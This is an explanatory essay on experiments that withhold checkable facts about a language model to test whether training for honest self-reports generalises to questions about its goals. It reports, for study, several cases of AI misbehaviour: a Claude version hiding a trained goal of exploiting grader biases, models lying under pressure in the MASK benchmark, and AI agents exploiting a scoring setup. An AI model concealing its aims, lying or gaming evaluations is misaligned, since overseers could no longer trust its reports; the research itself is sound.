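# Withholding Known Facts About a Model to Test Whether Its Honest Self-Reports Generalise

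## Self-reports that can be checked and self-reports that cannot

A self-report is an AI model's statement about itself, such as what it would do in some situation, why it gave an answer, or what it is trying to achieve. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, would like to rely on self-reports because asking a model takes seconds and most other ways of learning about it take far longer. But for many of the questions that matter, nobody can independently check the reply. To address this problem, some researchers train a model to report truthfully on some facts about itself, withhold other known facts from the training, and then score the model's reports on the withheld facts.

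Anyone with access to a model can check its answer to "Would you change this answer if I pushed back?" by pushing back many times and counting how often it changes its answer. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, did this with multiple-choice exam questions. They let a model answer, followed up with a user message insisting on a different option, and recorded how often the model abandoned a correct answer. They also asked each model to forecast this rate. Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, forecast 0% for every exam subject, but its measured rate varied by subject, so the forecast was wrong for at least some of them.

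There is no agreed way to check a model's answer to the other question, "What are you trying to achieve?", because many aims fit the same behaviour. A model that helps its users might be aiming to help them, or to gain the approval that helping brings. Running the model another thousand times does not resolve this, because nobody has specified which result would settle the question.

### Where the right answers come from

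In this field, ground truth means the correct answer, established by something other than the model's own report. The simplest way to get it is to run the model. In *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection*, Binder, Chua and colleagues asked models questions such as whether their reply to a given prompt would favour the short-term or the long-term option, then ran the prompt to check.

Models choose their words partly at random, so checking a self-report may take more than one run, and the fact being checked is often a rate. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) give an example chosen to illustrate failure. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 how likely its solution to a small programming exercise was to call any of a list of built-in functions. The model put the chance at 92%, but only one of five sampled solutions made such a call. Five samples give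 only a rough estimate of a rate, but if the true rate were 92%, a set of five would contain one call or none only about twice in ten thousand sets, so the forecast was badly off.

Altering the input provides a different kind of fact, about what affected an answer. Zeng and colleagues inserted a short misleading statement into a school-level maths problem that GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had both correctly answered as 623. GPT-5.5 then answered 622 in nine of ten trials and Gemini 3.1 Pro in all ten. When the researchers asked each model whether the edit would change its final number, both said no.

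This method can show that a sentence in the prompt swayed the answer, and so whether a report predicts the model's behaviour, but it does not reveal the internal steps in between, which limits its use for "why" questions. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) argues that a model's explanation comes from a separate computation, which runs after the answer exists, and that nothing guarantees this computation involves whatever drove the answer. If the explanation leaves out a sentence that demonstrably mattered, the transcript does not show whether the explaining computation never engaged with that sentence or used it without naming it.

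Developers know some facts about a model because they built it, such as its architecture, the tools it can call and the kinds of input it accepts. Perez and Long (2023), in *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports*, list such facts among those with straightforward answers. Researchers can also deliberately train a habit or an aim into a model, so they know what a truthful report of it would contain. For facts about internal processes, Perez and Long look to interpretability, the study of the computations inside a network. But in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic estimated that understanding the circuits behind even a prompt of a few dozen words took a few hours of human effort, and that its method captured only a fraction of the computation.

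### Accuracy and honesty

A self-report is accurate if it agrees with the ground truth. It is honest if it agrees with what the model takes to be true. *Truthful AI* (2021) writes out the difference as conditions that hold for every statement S:

- Truthful: if the system states S, then S is true.
- Undeluded: if the system believes S, then S is true.
- Honest: if the system states S, then it believes S.

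An honest and undeluded system is therefore truthful. The converse does not hold, because a system could state only truths while believing none of them, for instance if it has learned which sentences a grader marks as correct.

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's belief as the answer it gives when asked neutrally, provided that it gives the same answer across repeated and related questions. If the answers conflict, the benchmark records no belief. It then gives the model a reason to say something false, and counts a lie when the model's statement contradicts its belief. Across 27 models, training compute correlated positively with the accuracy of beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) and negatively with honesty under pressure (−0.60). Those models are now old, but greater accuracy still does not guarantee candour. In July 2026 Anthropic found Claude Opus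 5 more accurate overall than its predecessor, but also found "a surprising number of cases" in which it confidently stated an answer it was unsure of.

A self-report can be false for different reasons. Sometimes the model has no information about the fact and guesses. Sometimes it confabulates, producing a plausible story without access to what it describes. For example, when asked how it added 36 and 59, Claude described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1, but Anthropic's researchers found one internal pathway estimating the rough size of the sum and another working out the last digit. The model had presumably learned to explain addition from people's explanations, and had learned to do addition some other way.

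The word "confabulation" comes from neuropsychology. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) recounts that patients with certain brain lesions give false reasons for their own behaviour and sincerely believe them. It also recounts that Nisbett and Wilson showed in 1977 that healthy people invent reasons for their choices too. By the definitions above, a confabulating patient is honest and deluded.

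Concealment differs from ignorance because the model has the information and withholds or misstates it. Anthropic describes a version of Claude that researchers had trained to pursue the hidden goal of getting high scores from the automated graders used in training by exploiting their biases. The model was reluctant to reveal this goal when asked directly, though researchers found traces of it inside the network using interpretability tools. An overseer most needs to detect this kind of reluctance, but a wrong answer alone is not enough to identify it. Llama's forecast of 0% could reflect ignorance or self-flattery. Llama also forecast 0% for "a capable AI assistant" in general, which makes self-flattery less plausible, but Blandfort and Pawar concede that their experiments cannot fully separate ignorance from strategic misreporting.

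The neutral-question method is also hard to apply to questions about goals. It works for a fact such as the American poverty rate because a model has no reason to misstate the figure when nobody is pressuring it. A model that is hiding a goal has a reason to misstate it whenever anyone asks, so no question about that goal is neutral. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls the concept of honesty "operationally undefined" where researchers have no insight into what a model takes to be true.

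### What a training supervisor can reward

Developers change how a model reports on itself mainly by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output. In one version, the model learns to reproduce correct answers that someone supplies. In another, called reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, each answer receives a score called a reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers often leave the original weights unchanged and train an adapter, a small, detachable set of extra weights that modifies the model's behaviour.

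Zeng and colleagues trained models this way using LoRA, a common type of adapter. For a yes-or-no question about whether an edit would change the model's answer, a reply in the right format earned half a point, and a reply that matched the measured behaviour earned a full point more. They measured that behaviour once, before training, assuming that a small adapter would leave most of it unchanged. Re-measuring it periodically made no significant difference to their results. However, the assumption does not always hold. When Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned models on records of their own conduct, the conduct shifted, and the models' reports partly described how they had behaved before.

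In such a scheme, the training supervisor (whoever or whatever supplies the labels or rewards) cannot see what the model believes, so it can only compare the model's report with the fact. One model might learn to state what it believes about itself, while another learns to predict what the supervisor will mark as correct. Both would give the same answers and earn the same reward on questions that the supervisor can check and both models can answer. Their answers would differ only where the supervisor has no answer or a mistaken one, as is the case with questions about goals.

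*Truthful AI* points out a further risk of rewarding the wrong answer. If training favours both honesty and some false statement, a system can satisfy both by coming to believe the falsehood. On this argument, a developer who rewarded a model for saying it has good aims could end up with a model that sincerely misdescribes itself.

### Privileged access

A report may be accurate, and even honest, without coming from self-knowledge. Philosophers use the term privileged access for the special relation people have to their own mental states. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger. You know you are hungry without watching yourself, while other people have to infer it from your face or words. For an AI model, privileged access means knowledge of itself that another equally capable and informed model could not match.

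Under Binder and colleagues' test, a model has introspective access to a fact if it reports the fact correctly and a stronger model, given the first model's training data, does not. "I am GPT-4o" fails this test even when true, because the sentence probably appears in the training data or in the developer's instructions. Whether "I am bad at three-digit multiplication" passes depends on how the model was trained. If the training data included many corrections of the model's multiplication, a stronger model given that data could draw the same conclusion. If it included none, the report might be introspective.

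*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) counts a process as introspection only if it is more reliable than what a third party could manage with equal or less computation. Its test case is temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. A model that correctly names its own temperature after writing a sentence might be inferring it from the text, as any reader could. Song and colleagues found that models were no better at judging their own temperature than that of other models. A survey of the wider evidence, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), concludes that privileged access is possible on certain tasks under favourable conditions but is neither universal nor reliable.

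A self-report can be useful even without privileged access. Zeng and colleagues deliberately count a report as successful whenever it matches behaviour, whatever information the model drew on. But the source of that information matters a great deal for questions about goals, because a model that answers from general knowledge of how AI assistants behave will describe a typical assistant's aims even if its own are unusual.

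### Treating checkable facts as uncheckable

Researchers can pick some facts about a model that they are able to check, train the model as though nobody could check them, and see whether it reports them honestly anyway. In 2023, Perez and Long proposed a version of this in which researchers train a model to answer many kinds of question about itself with known answers, hold out whole categories of question, and test the model on those. The training supervisor sees only some of the answers, while the experimenter has all of them. For example, the supervisor might reward accurate forecasts of how the model responds to pushback, but have no information about which sentence in a prompt swayed an answer. The experimenter then asks the model about those sentences. If its reports there have improved, the model has learned something broader than how to answer the questions used in training, and there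 is some reason to hope that the improvement extends to questions for which no one has the answer. Perez and Long said explicitly that they hoped for this but were not confident it would work.

Self-reports could extend oversight to situations that developers have not tested. Tests of behaviour cover a small part of what a deployed model will meet, and long tasks involving tools and other parties are difficult to stage. Self-reports might also reveal things that an auditor, a person examining a model for problems, would not find in the records. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) observes that the auditor already has the training data, so a report is valuable when it describes behaviour that the data do not make obvious. Some of the models in that work had learned broad misbehaviour from narrow examples. The report "I give false information" would be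 more useful to the auditor than an admission that the model can claim the moon is made of cheese, which would only repeat a training example. However, Binder and colleagues warn that a model able to introspect might work out how its developers are evaluating it and use that to get around their oversight.

Perez and Long instead wanted evidence on whether AI systems have experiences, desires or other states that would give them moral status, meaning a claim to consideration for their own sake. Self-reports are the main evidence for such states in humans, but they are weak evidence in language models, because the training text is full of people describing pain and desire, and because, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes, the same model can play a character that claims to be conscious or one that denies it. According to the same work, the field is still far from what Perez and Long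 proposed. Anthropic nonetheless interviews its models as part of its welfare assessments. In June 2026 it reported that one of them, Mythos 5, repeatedly asked for verification of its self-reports. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Opus 5* (2026) that in the next assessment, Opus 5 called its own reports unreliable 97% of the time. That disclaimer is also a self-report, and training could have produced it whether or not it is true.

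## How an experiment withholds facts and scores the result

An experiment of this kind starts from a list of question categories whose answers researchers can find out. Suppose they choose four: how often a model abandons a correct answer under pushback, how accurately it answers a given kind of exam question, which sentence in a prompt swayed its answer, and which habits an earlier round of fine-tuning gave it. They then work through these steps:

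1. Establish the ground truth for all four categories, by running the model, editing its prompts or training the habits in themselves.
2. Give the training supervisor the answers for some categories, such as pushback and exam accuracy. These are the trained categories.
3. Train the model to report truthfully on the trained categories.
4. Ask the model about the others, the withheld categories, and score its reports against answers that the supervisor never had.

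Researchers call it "transfer" if training on some categories of questions improves the model's reports on a withheld category. The target category is questions that nobody can yet check, such as those about the model's goals.

The answers in step 4 have to describe the model as it is after training. In Blandfort and Pawar's experiments, fine-tuning changed Llama-3.3-70B's measured behaviour more than six times as much as DeepSeek-V4-Flash's. An answer key made before training would have been badly out of date for Llama, though nearly right for DeepSeek.

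### Christiano's grid

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano described this design in 2021, before it was used on self-reports. His example in *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* was translation. He imagined a language model that had learned to predict English and French text without seeing many translations, and developers who wanted it to answer questions in English about French sentences. The questions covered grammar, definitions and tone. He supposed that people could check grammar in a textbook and definitions in a dictionary, but had no way to check tone.

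| | Grammar | Definitions | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the knowledge to predict text | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Gives accurate answers about it | ✓ | ✓ | ? |

A tick means that training has selected for the ability. The experiment tests whether training that fills five of the cells also fills the sixth. Christiano took the grid from a talk by John Schulman, who had suggested that generalisation may be more likely when it amounts to completing one. Researchers can check the sixth cell with the help of bilingual people, who supply answers about grammar and definitions during training and grade the answers about tone only after it.

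The top row is meant to distinguish a model that answers badly about tone because it does not understand tone from one that understands tone but does not report it. If the model already uses tone to predict French text, a bad answer suggests a failure to report. The top row is harder to fill for self-knowledge, because a model that gives way under pushback may contain no information about how often it does so.

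Comparing scores across categories can mislead, since tone may be harder than grammar. Christiano therefore recommended comparing models on the same category, with one trained on it and the other not. To test grammar, for example, researchers would train one model on all three categories and another on only definitions and tone, then give both the same grammar questions. The difference between their scores measures how much withholding grammar lowers performance.

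Christiano also wanted few categories, around three to five. Machine learning usually generalises better from a great variety of similar examples, so a thousand categories would probably produce better scores on the withheld one. But he thought developers would eventually face very few categories: questions that people can answer quickly, questions that take careful thought, questions that careful people get wrong but a very thorough analysis gets right, and questions that people never get right. Each category is a jump to a new kind of question, and developers would have to infer the last jump from two or three earlier ones. Success with a thousand closely spaced categories would be weak evidence about that situation. He still saw value in varying the number of categories and the questions within each one.

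Christiano doubted that "grammar / definition / tone" was the best division, and listed others. Researchers could train on German and Spanish and test on French, train on sentences up to an eighth-grade reading level and test on college-level ones, or train on fiction and news and test on informal dialogue. He guessed that plain training on two categories would not generalise to a third, but thought that also rewarding plausible answers in the withheld category would make this more likely. His underlying worry was that a model would answer with what the overseer wants to hear, which he called the instrumental policy, although he expected the models of the time to fail for more mundane reasons first.

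### Applying the grid to self-knowledge

Perez and Long drew a similar grid whose columns are concepts a model might apply to itself. The training concepts are "uncertainty" and "task performance", the validation concepts are "internal representation" and "influenced your answer", and the concept for the experiment itself is "desire". The top row shows whether the model has learned the concept, and the bottom row shows whether it can apply the concept to itself. Every cell has a tick except the one for whether the model can apply "desire" to itself, which has a question mark.

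In Christiano's example, bilingual graders eventually check the last cell. Nobody can do that for desire, the target category here, so the evidence has to come from the two validation concepts, which are the withheld categories. If the model answered the validation questions correctly, Perez and Long would have some confidence in its reports about desire, and more confidence the more those questions differed from the training questions.

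A model could still answer the question about desire from what it has read about AI systems. To estimate how much its self-knowledge adds, Perez and Long proposed training a control model. Both models would learn to answer ordinary factual questions, such as when George Washington was born. The main model would also learn to answer questions about itself, such as "What is your average accuracy on SAT math questions?" The control model would instead learn to answer questions about the world, such as what the average accuracy on SAT maths questions is. The two sets of questions should match as closely as possible in style and vocabulary, so that the models differ mainly in whether their training called for self-knowledge.

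Researchers would then ask both models whether they have desires and divide one probability by the other:

ratio = P(main model says yes) ÷ P(control model says yes)

With invented figures of 30% and 20%, the ratio is 1.5. Perez and Long call this an odds ratio, though strictly an odds ratio compares p ÷ (1 − p) for each model, which here gives about 1.7. On either calculation, they would read a result above 1 as introspective evidence for desires and a result below 1 as evidence against them.

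That reading depends heavily on how well the two sets of questions match. Training on thousands of questions addressed to "you" might make a model more willing to attribute all sorts of states to itself, which would raise the ratio above 1 without any self-knowledge. The comparison with the control is more reliable in the validation columns, where researchers know the right answers and can check whether the main model is more accurate than the control as well as more willing to say yes.

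### Measuring transfer

An accuracy figure for a withheld category is hard to interpret without knowing how accurate the model could have become. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, met the same difficulty in a related experiment. They wanted to know how well a weak supervisor can train a stronger model, as people may one day have to do with AI systems that exceed them. They trained a small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a large model on those partly wrong labels. They also trained a copy of the large model on correct labels, to see what it could achieve. Their measure is the performance gap recovered:

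performance gap recovered = (weak-to-strong score − weak score) ÷ (strong ceiling − weak score)

The weak score is the small supervisor's own score, the weak-to-strong score is that of the large model trained on the supervisor's labels, and the ceiling is that of the large model trained on correct labels. A result of 0 means the large model did no better than its supervisor, and 1 means it did as well as it would have with correct labels. On standard language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when its supervisor was at the level of GPT-2, a far weaker model. It recovered nearly 80% when the researchers added a training term that reinforced its confident predictions even where they contradicted the labels. When predicting which of several chatbot replies people would prefer, the large models usually recovered only about 10%.

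The supervisor in that experiment labels everything and is sometimes wrong. A supervisor in a withholding experiment is right about the trained categories and has no labels for the rest. The formula needs only a small change to give transfer recovered:

transfer recovered = (T − U) ÷ (D − U)

All three scores are measured on the same withheld category. U is the untrained model's score, T is the score after training on other categories, and D is the score after training directly on the withheld category, using different questions from those in the test.

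In an invented example, the untrained model answers 55% of the withheld questions correctly. Training on other categories raises this to 67%, and direct training raises it to 85%. Transfer recovered is (67 − 55) ÷ (85 − 55) = 12 ÷ 30, or 40%.

The percentage is a rough estimate. If the test had 500 questions and the two scores varied independently, the gain of 0.12 would have a margin of error of about 0.06. Transfer recovered could then be between 20% and 60%, before allowing for error in the direct-training score. The formula can also give extreme values when direct training achieves little. Had D been 0.58, the same gain of 0.12 would have given 400%. The percentage can therefore be interpreted only alongside the three scores used to calculate it.

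A larger problem is that another model might score almost as well. Suppose an equally capable model, trained on the same examples about the first model, predicts the first model's behaviour on the withheld questions and scores 0.66. It has no access to the first model's inner workings, so it must be using the shared training examples and general knowledge of how AI models behave. The first model's advantage is 0.01, or about 3% of the gap between 0.55 and 0.85, well within chance. The 40% is still a real gain in accuracy, but it is almost no evidence of self-knowledge.

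Researchers call for this comparison under various names, and it takes two main forms. They can ask the same question about AI models in general, or have another model answer it. Either one is a generic control, which helps show how much of a correct report is about the model itself. Blandfort and Pawar used both. They showed models the exact test questions and asked them to forecast their own rates of various behaviours. The forecasts had an average correlation of 0.24 with the measured rates, where 1 would be perfect agreement in pattern and 0 none. The correlation was 0.28 when the question was about capable AI agents in general, and 0.35 for the average of what other models said about themselves. Averaging raises that last figure by cancelling some of the individual models' errors, but the answers about AI agents in general had no such advantage and still matched the measured rates as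 well as the models' forecasts about themselves.

A control can also improve during training, and researchers then have to subtract its gain from the model's. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B on records of its own behaviour, and the correlation between its self-reports and its behaviour on a test of demographic bias rose by 0.218. But the control, a forecast based only on how other models behave, also improved, by 0.126, because the fine-tuning had made Llama more like the others. That leaves a gain of 0.092 that might be specific to Llama.

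The fairest outside model for comparison is one that received the same training as the model under test. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) describes how researchers trained both Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to explain how Qwen3-8B's output changes when someone alters its internal activity or removes part of its input. They also tested a copy of Qwen3-8B without this training. That copy provides a baseline for measuring what the training added, and Llama's results show how much of that an outside model could learn.

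### Leaked facts

Transfer recovered and the generic controls are valid only if the model under test did not get the withheld answers some other way. Perez and Long suggest removing passages from the training text that describe the capabilities or architecture of the model or of similar models. They would also stop the model from producing many outputs on a topic and drawing conclusions from them, since anyone with those outputs could draw the same conclusions.

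Deleting explicit statements of a fact is not enough to withhold it, because a model can sometimes infer the fact from the remaining data. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) reports an experiment in which GPT-3.5 was trained on the distances between known cities and an unknown "City 50337". No single training document identified the city, and the known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres away. When the unknown city was Paris, the model could often correctly answer which country it was in or what people commonly ate there. The training data included about 5,000 examples for each unknown place. In another task, models saw only the results of individual coin flips and could then say whether the coin was biased. Such inference was unreliable, especially for smaller models and complicated patterns, but GPT-4 was better at it than GPT-3.5, and current models are far more capable than either.

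The same thing could easily happen with self-reports. Suppose the training supervisor rewards a model for predicting its replies to several thousand individual prompts, and the withheld category covers whether the model generally prefers cautious options. Nobody has told the model that it is cautious, but it could work this out from the replies, just as Paris could be worked out from the distances.

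*The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) uses a training set of 6,000 short dialogues that give a model one of five conceptions of itself. The researchers filtered out anything that stated or implied a preference, a desire, an intention, an action, a value judgment or a claim about experience, and had Claude Opus 5 review every dialogue. They conclude that any later effect on behaviour cannot come from the training data itself. A filter cannot guarantee this, because Opus 5 reviewed the dialogues pair by pair, and the distance experiment shows that a set of documents can convey a fact that none of them contains.

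Text can also carry a trait that no reader would notice in it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers told one model to be obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. Another model, trained only on those numbers, sometimes developed a preference for cats too. The title attributes the effect to LoRA adapters, which self-report experiments also use. The effect threatens the outside-model control in particular, because an outside model trained on the first model's text may pick up some of that model's habits. Its accurate answers would then no longer show what a true outsider could infer.

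What the model read before the experiment can also distort the result. Burns and colleagues call this problem pretraining leakage. Their language tasks probably resembled text that GPT-4 had already seen, which could make their results too optimistic. To check, they used an image model that had learned from unlabelled pictures and so could not have seen the answers. They still recovered between 40% and 60% of the gap. Christiano had a similar concern about his own example, which used questions about French. Honest answers to such questions appear in ordinary text more often than convincing nonsense does, so a model might learn honesty easily there for reasons that would not apply to knowledge no human has. He suggested using a model that plays Go or StarCraft and has never read about the game.

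Computer vision offers a way to detect this kind of leak. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) studied image classifiers that are trained on some styles of picture and tested on a new one. On one collection of household and office objects, adjusting only the last layer of a pretrained network gave 67.9% accuracy, while retraining the whole network gave 65.5%. Most of the success evidently came from pretraining, and very little from the training styles. Perez and Long's control is a comparable check for self-reports, because it tests whether a model trained on matched questions that don't involve self-knowledge improves as much as the main model.

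### Near-duplicate categories

Even with no leak, success on a withheld category proves little about generalisation if the category only rewords a trained one. A model that has learned to answer "Would you change your answer if the user objected?" has more or less learned to answer "Would you stand by your answer if the user expressed doubt?" as well.

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, measured how much such overlap can inflate a score. They reworded half of the problems in a reasoning benchmark called MuSR and trained the language model Olmo 3 on the reworded versions. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on that half and by about as much on the other half, which the model had not seen in any form. Accuracy did not change on a related benchmark. The model was already scoring close to chance there, which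 weakens the comparison, but the researchers found mostly the same pattern elsewhere. Training on text that only resembled the MuSR problems, without restating them, barely changed accuracy.

Software that searches for repeated wording misses most of these cases. Spiesberger and colleagues applied the filters that AI companies have described for their own models, and no single method removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates in meaning the team had found. The designer of a withholding experiment therefore has to compare what the questions require rather than rely on their wording.

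Researchers can also deliberately vary how much the test differs from the training. In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025), models learned to explain a classification by naming, hiding or changing a single word of the input. The researchers then changed the format slightly by allowing any number of words. They made a larger change by testing models trained on one classification task on the others. In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) constructed 69 shifts between training and test conditions to study how models that score other models' answers generalise to cases where human feedback is unreliable. They kept the 15 hardest as a benchmark. A single percentage for transfer doesn't show whether the test changed only the wording or the subject.

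### Choosing methods by their score on the withheld category

Researchers usually train more than once, trying different reward schemes, prompts and adapter sizes. They check the withheld score after each attempt and keep the version that did best. Even though the supervisor has no access to the withheld labels, each choice the researchers make using that score passes a little information about the labels into the version they keep.

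Chance alone can then make a method look successful. If 20 training methods all have a true accuracy of 0.60 on the withheld category, and the experiment measures each with a standard error of 0.02, the best of the 20 will score about 0.64 on average. With the untrained and direct-training scores from the earlier example, transfer recovered would appear to be 29% when it is really 17%.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, found that many papers on image classifiers did not report how their settings had been chosen, so the test data might have guided the choice. They reran nine algorithms on seven collections of images, training 45,900 networks under the same rules. Ordinary training, with no special technique for generalisation, did as well as the best specialised methods. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021)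 cites their observation that, on one well-known test with coloured digits, most of the reported gains disappeared once researchers stopped using the test condition to choose the model.

Automated research makes the problem worse. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) had nine AI agents try to raise performance gap recovered on a set of chat preferences. Two of the human researchers had reached 0.23 after seven days of tuning existing methods, while the agents reached 0.97 in five days. But the agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, and they found ways to exploit the scoring that none of the researchers had foreseen. Wen and colleagues concede that the test set had in effect become a validation set, the data on which researchers tune a method. On datasets the agents had not worked on, one of their ideas worked for both maths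 and coding, and another worked for maths but failed on coding. When the team tried one of the better methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the score rose by half a point, which was within the noise.

### Rotating the withheld category and locking one away

One remedy is to rotate the withheld category. With four categories, researchers train four models, each with a different category left out, and average the models' scores on the categories they didn't train on. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call this leave-one-domain-out cross-validation. A method then has to work for every category, so a lucky match between one method and one category counts for less. Rotation also provides the comparison Christiano wanted, because for each category, three models trained on it and one did not.

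Testing each model on several withheld categories also helps. Yu and colleagues measured how much choosing settings on the test data inflates accuracy. The inflation shrank by 35% to 79%, depending on the images, when one choice of settings had to serve three test conditions at once.

Rotation cannot stop researchers from gradually adapting their methods to the whole set, because after enough rounds every category has influenced some decision. Researchers can avoid this by setting one category aside at the start, settling the method on the others, and scoring it on the reserved category only once. Burns and colleagues did something similar by holding out their largest model, GPT-4, and about half of their language tasks while they developed their methods.

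Blandfort and Pawar held out part of each behavioural test, and did no tuning on one test, which covered harmful choices by AI agents. They wrote down 13 expected results before scoring the held-out data. Nine came out as predicted, one partly did, and three failed. One failure concerned a method that forecasts a model's behaviour by running the model on similar, newly written scenarios. In development, showing the real test questions to the scenario writer had improved the correlation by 0.22. Without the held-out data, the paper would have reported this improvement as a finding, but on that data the change was −0.01.

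Researchers who must consult the locked data more than once can limit what they learn from it. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz allowed 20 looks for each algorithm and labelled the results as not comparable with properly blind ones. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) gives a procedure for checking many hypotheses, each chosen in light of earlier results, against the same reserved data, with a mathematical guarantee against overfitting to that data. Such techniques add a little random noise to each reported score, which makes small differences too unreliable to pursue.

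These precautions are hard to apply with only a handful of categories, which is what Christiano prefers. An experiment with five categories can lock away one and rotate the other four. Even if the locked category contains a thousand questions, enough to measure the model's accuracy on it quite precisely, it is still only one example of a jump from familiar questions to unfamiliar ones. As Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out, averaging over the rotation assumes that the training and testing categories come from a common pool. If questions about goals do not belong to the same pool as questions about pushback and exam scores, a good average over the checkable categories does not predict how truthfully the model will answer questions about goals.

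## What a withheld category must share with the question it stands for

Using withheld categories as evidence about a model's goals takes three steps:

1. Training on some categories made the model's reports more honest on withheld categories too.
2. Questions about goals resemble the withheld categories in whatever governs that spread.
3. So the training probably made reports about goals more honest as well.

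An experiment can support step 1, although its scores measure accuracy, and treating them as evidence of honesty takes some interpretation. The experiment does not measure the resemblance in step 2, so researchers have to argue for that separately.

This is an argument from analogy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), nobody has formulated an acceptable general rule for such arguments. Counting similarities does not work. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued that other planets might have life because, like Earth, they orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons. John Stuart Mill seems to have rejected the argument because people knew so little about the planets' other properties that might matter. Questions about pushback and questions about goals both address the model as "you" and ask it to describe itself,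 but these similarities may have no bearing on whether it answers honestly.

The philosopher Paul Bartha sets two requirements for a good analogy. In the known case, the shared features must be clearly connected to the feature to be inferred. The unknown case must not differ in a way that would break this connection. For self-reports, researchers need some idea of why honesty spread to the withheld categories, and no reason to think that the cause is missing when the question is about goals.

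But how could they know that without already being able to check reports about goals? The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this problem the extrapolator's circle. Trott's *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* recounts Steel's example of aflatoxins. These cause cancer in rats, but studies had not found that they do in mice. Scientists could not ethically test which animal was the better model by feeding aflatoxins to people. Instead, they compared stages of metabolism and found that mice detoxify the substance very effectively at one stage, while rats and humans do not. They could therefore conclude that the rat was the better model without a human trial.

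Researchers studying self-reports can also compare parts of the process without knowing the model's goals. How much they need to compare depends on the conclusion they want. Khosrowi (2021), in *What's (Successful) Extrapolation?*, points out that claims about the size of an effect need stronger assumptions than claims that an effect exists. For example, concluding that training made reports about goals somewhat more honest takes less evidence than concluding that it achieved 40% of what direct training would have.

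### Five conditions

The resemblance in step 2 can be divided into five conditions:

- There is a definite fact to report.
- The model has access to it.
- The same kind of process produces the report.
- The pressure to misreport is similar.
- Earlier training has shaped the answers to a similar degree.

These five conditions are most useful for finding mismatches between a withheld category and the target question, because each can fail while the others hold, at least approximately. A match on all five would be enough to carry the result over to the target if the conditions determined whether honesty generalises, but nobody has shown that they do.

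The withheld category and the target question must both concern a definite fact. Suppose the withheld category covers which of two file formats a model uses more often for a certain task, and the target question is which of two equally bland subjects it would rather write a poem about. The model picks whichever subject comes first, and rewording the question reverses its choice. Even if it can accurately predict each choice, has no reason to lie and has learned no stock reply, it has no stable preference to report.

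Experimenters can detect this by measuring the supposed preference in several reasonable ways. If the results disagree by more than chance allows, the question has no single answer. But if a model picks each subject half the time however the experimenter asks, there is a definite answer, which is that the model is indifferent. In a related check on their behavioural tests, Blandfort and Pawar estimated how well a perfect forecaster could score given the measurement noise, and dropped cases where the behaviour was too noisy or too nearly constant to forecast meaningfully.

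The model must have similar **access** to the answers to the withheld question and the target question. The withheld question might be whether the model's reply to one prompt will open with a question, while the target is how often its replies do so across ten thousand varied prompts. Both answers are equally definite and harmless, but a language model produces text through a series of forward passes, each a single run through the network that yields one word or part of a word. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a property of one reply is present in the pass that produces it, so training can connect a report to it, whereas a rate across contexts "is represented in no single forward pass".

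One sign that a model lacks access to its own states is that an outsider with the same information predicts the model just as well. When Blandfort and Pawar gave a separate model the record of another model's past behaviour, its forecasts had a correlation of 0.28 with the measured rates, compared with 0.19 for the model reading its own record. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) revisits an experiment in which models learned to predict labels derived from their own internal activity. Even small classifiers that saw only the input to the network's first layer matched or beat the models.

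The choice of outsider also matters. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) cites a study of judgments about language in which a model's reports seemed to fit that model best largely because of how similar the models were to each other. A tie with an outsider could also mean that the model has access but does not use it. If the tie persists even after training directly on the category, a lack of access becomes the more likely explanation.

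**A withheld category must involve the same kind of process as the question it stands for.** Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, trained small language models to report the activation of a single neuron, which is how strongly that unit of the network responds at a given word. After ordinary fine-tuning, the reports correlated strongly with the true values on new text. The researchers then overwrote the neuron's value while the model was running. When the neuron was in a late layer and the word came well before the question, the reports tracked the new values no better than chance. The models had apparently learned to infer the neuron's activity from other signals that usually accompany it, which Tang and colleagues call causal bypass.

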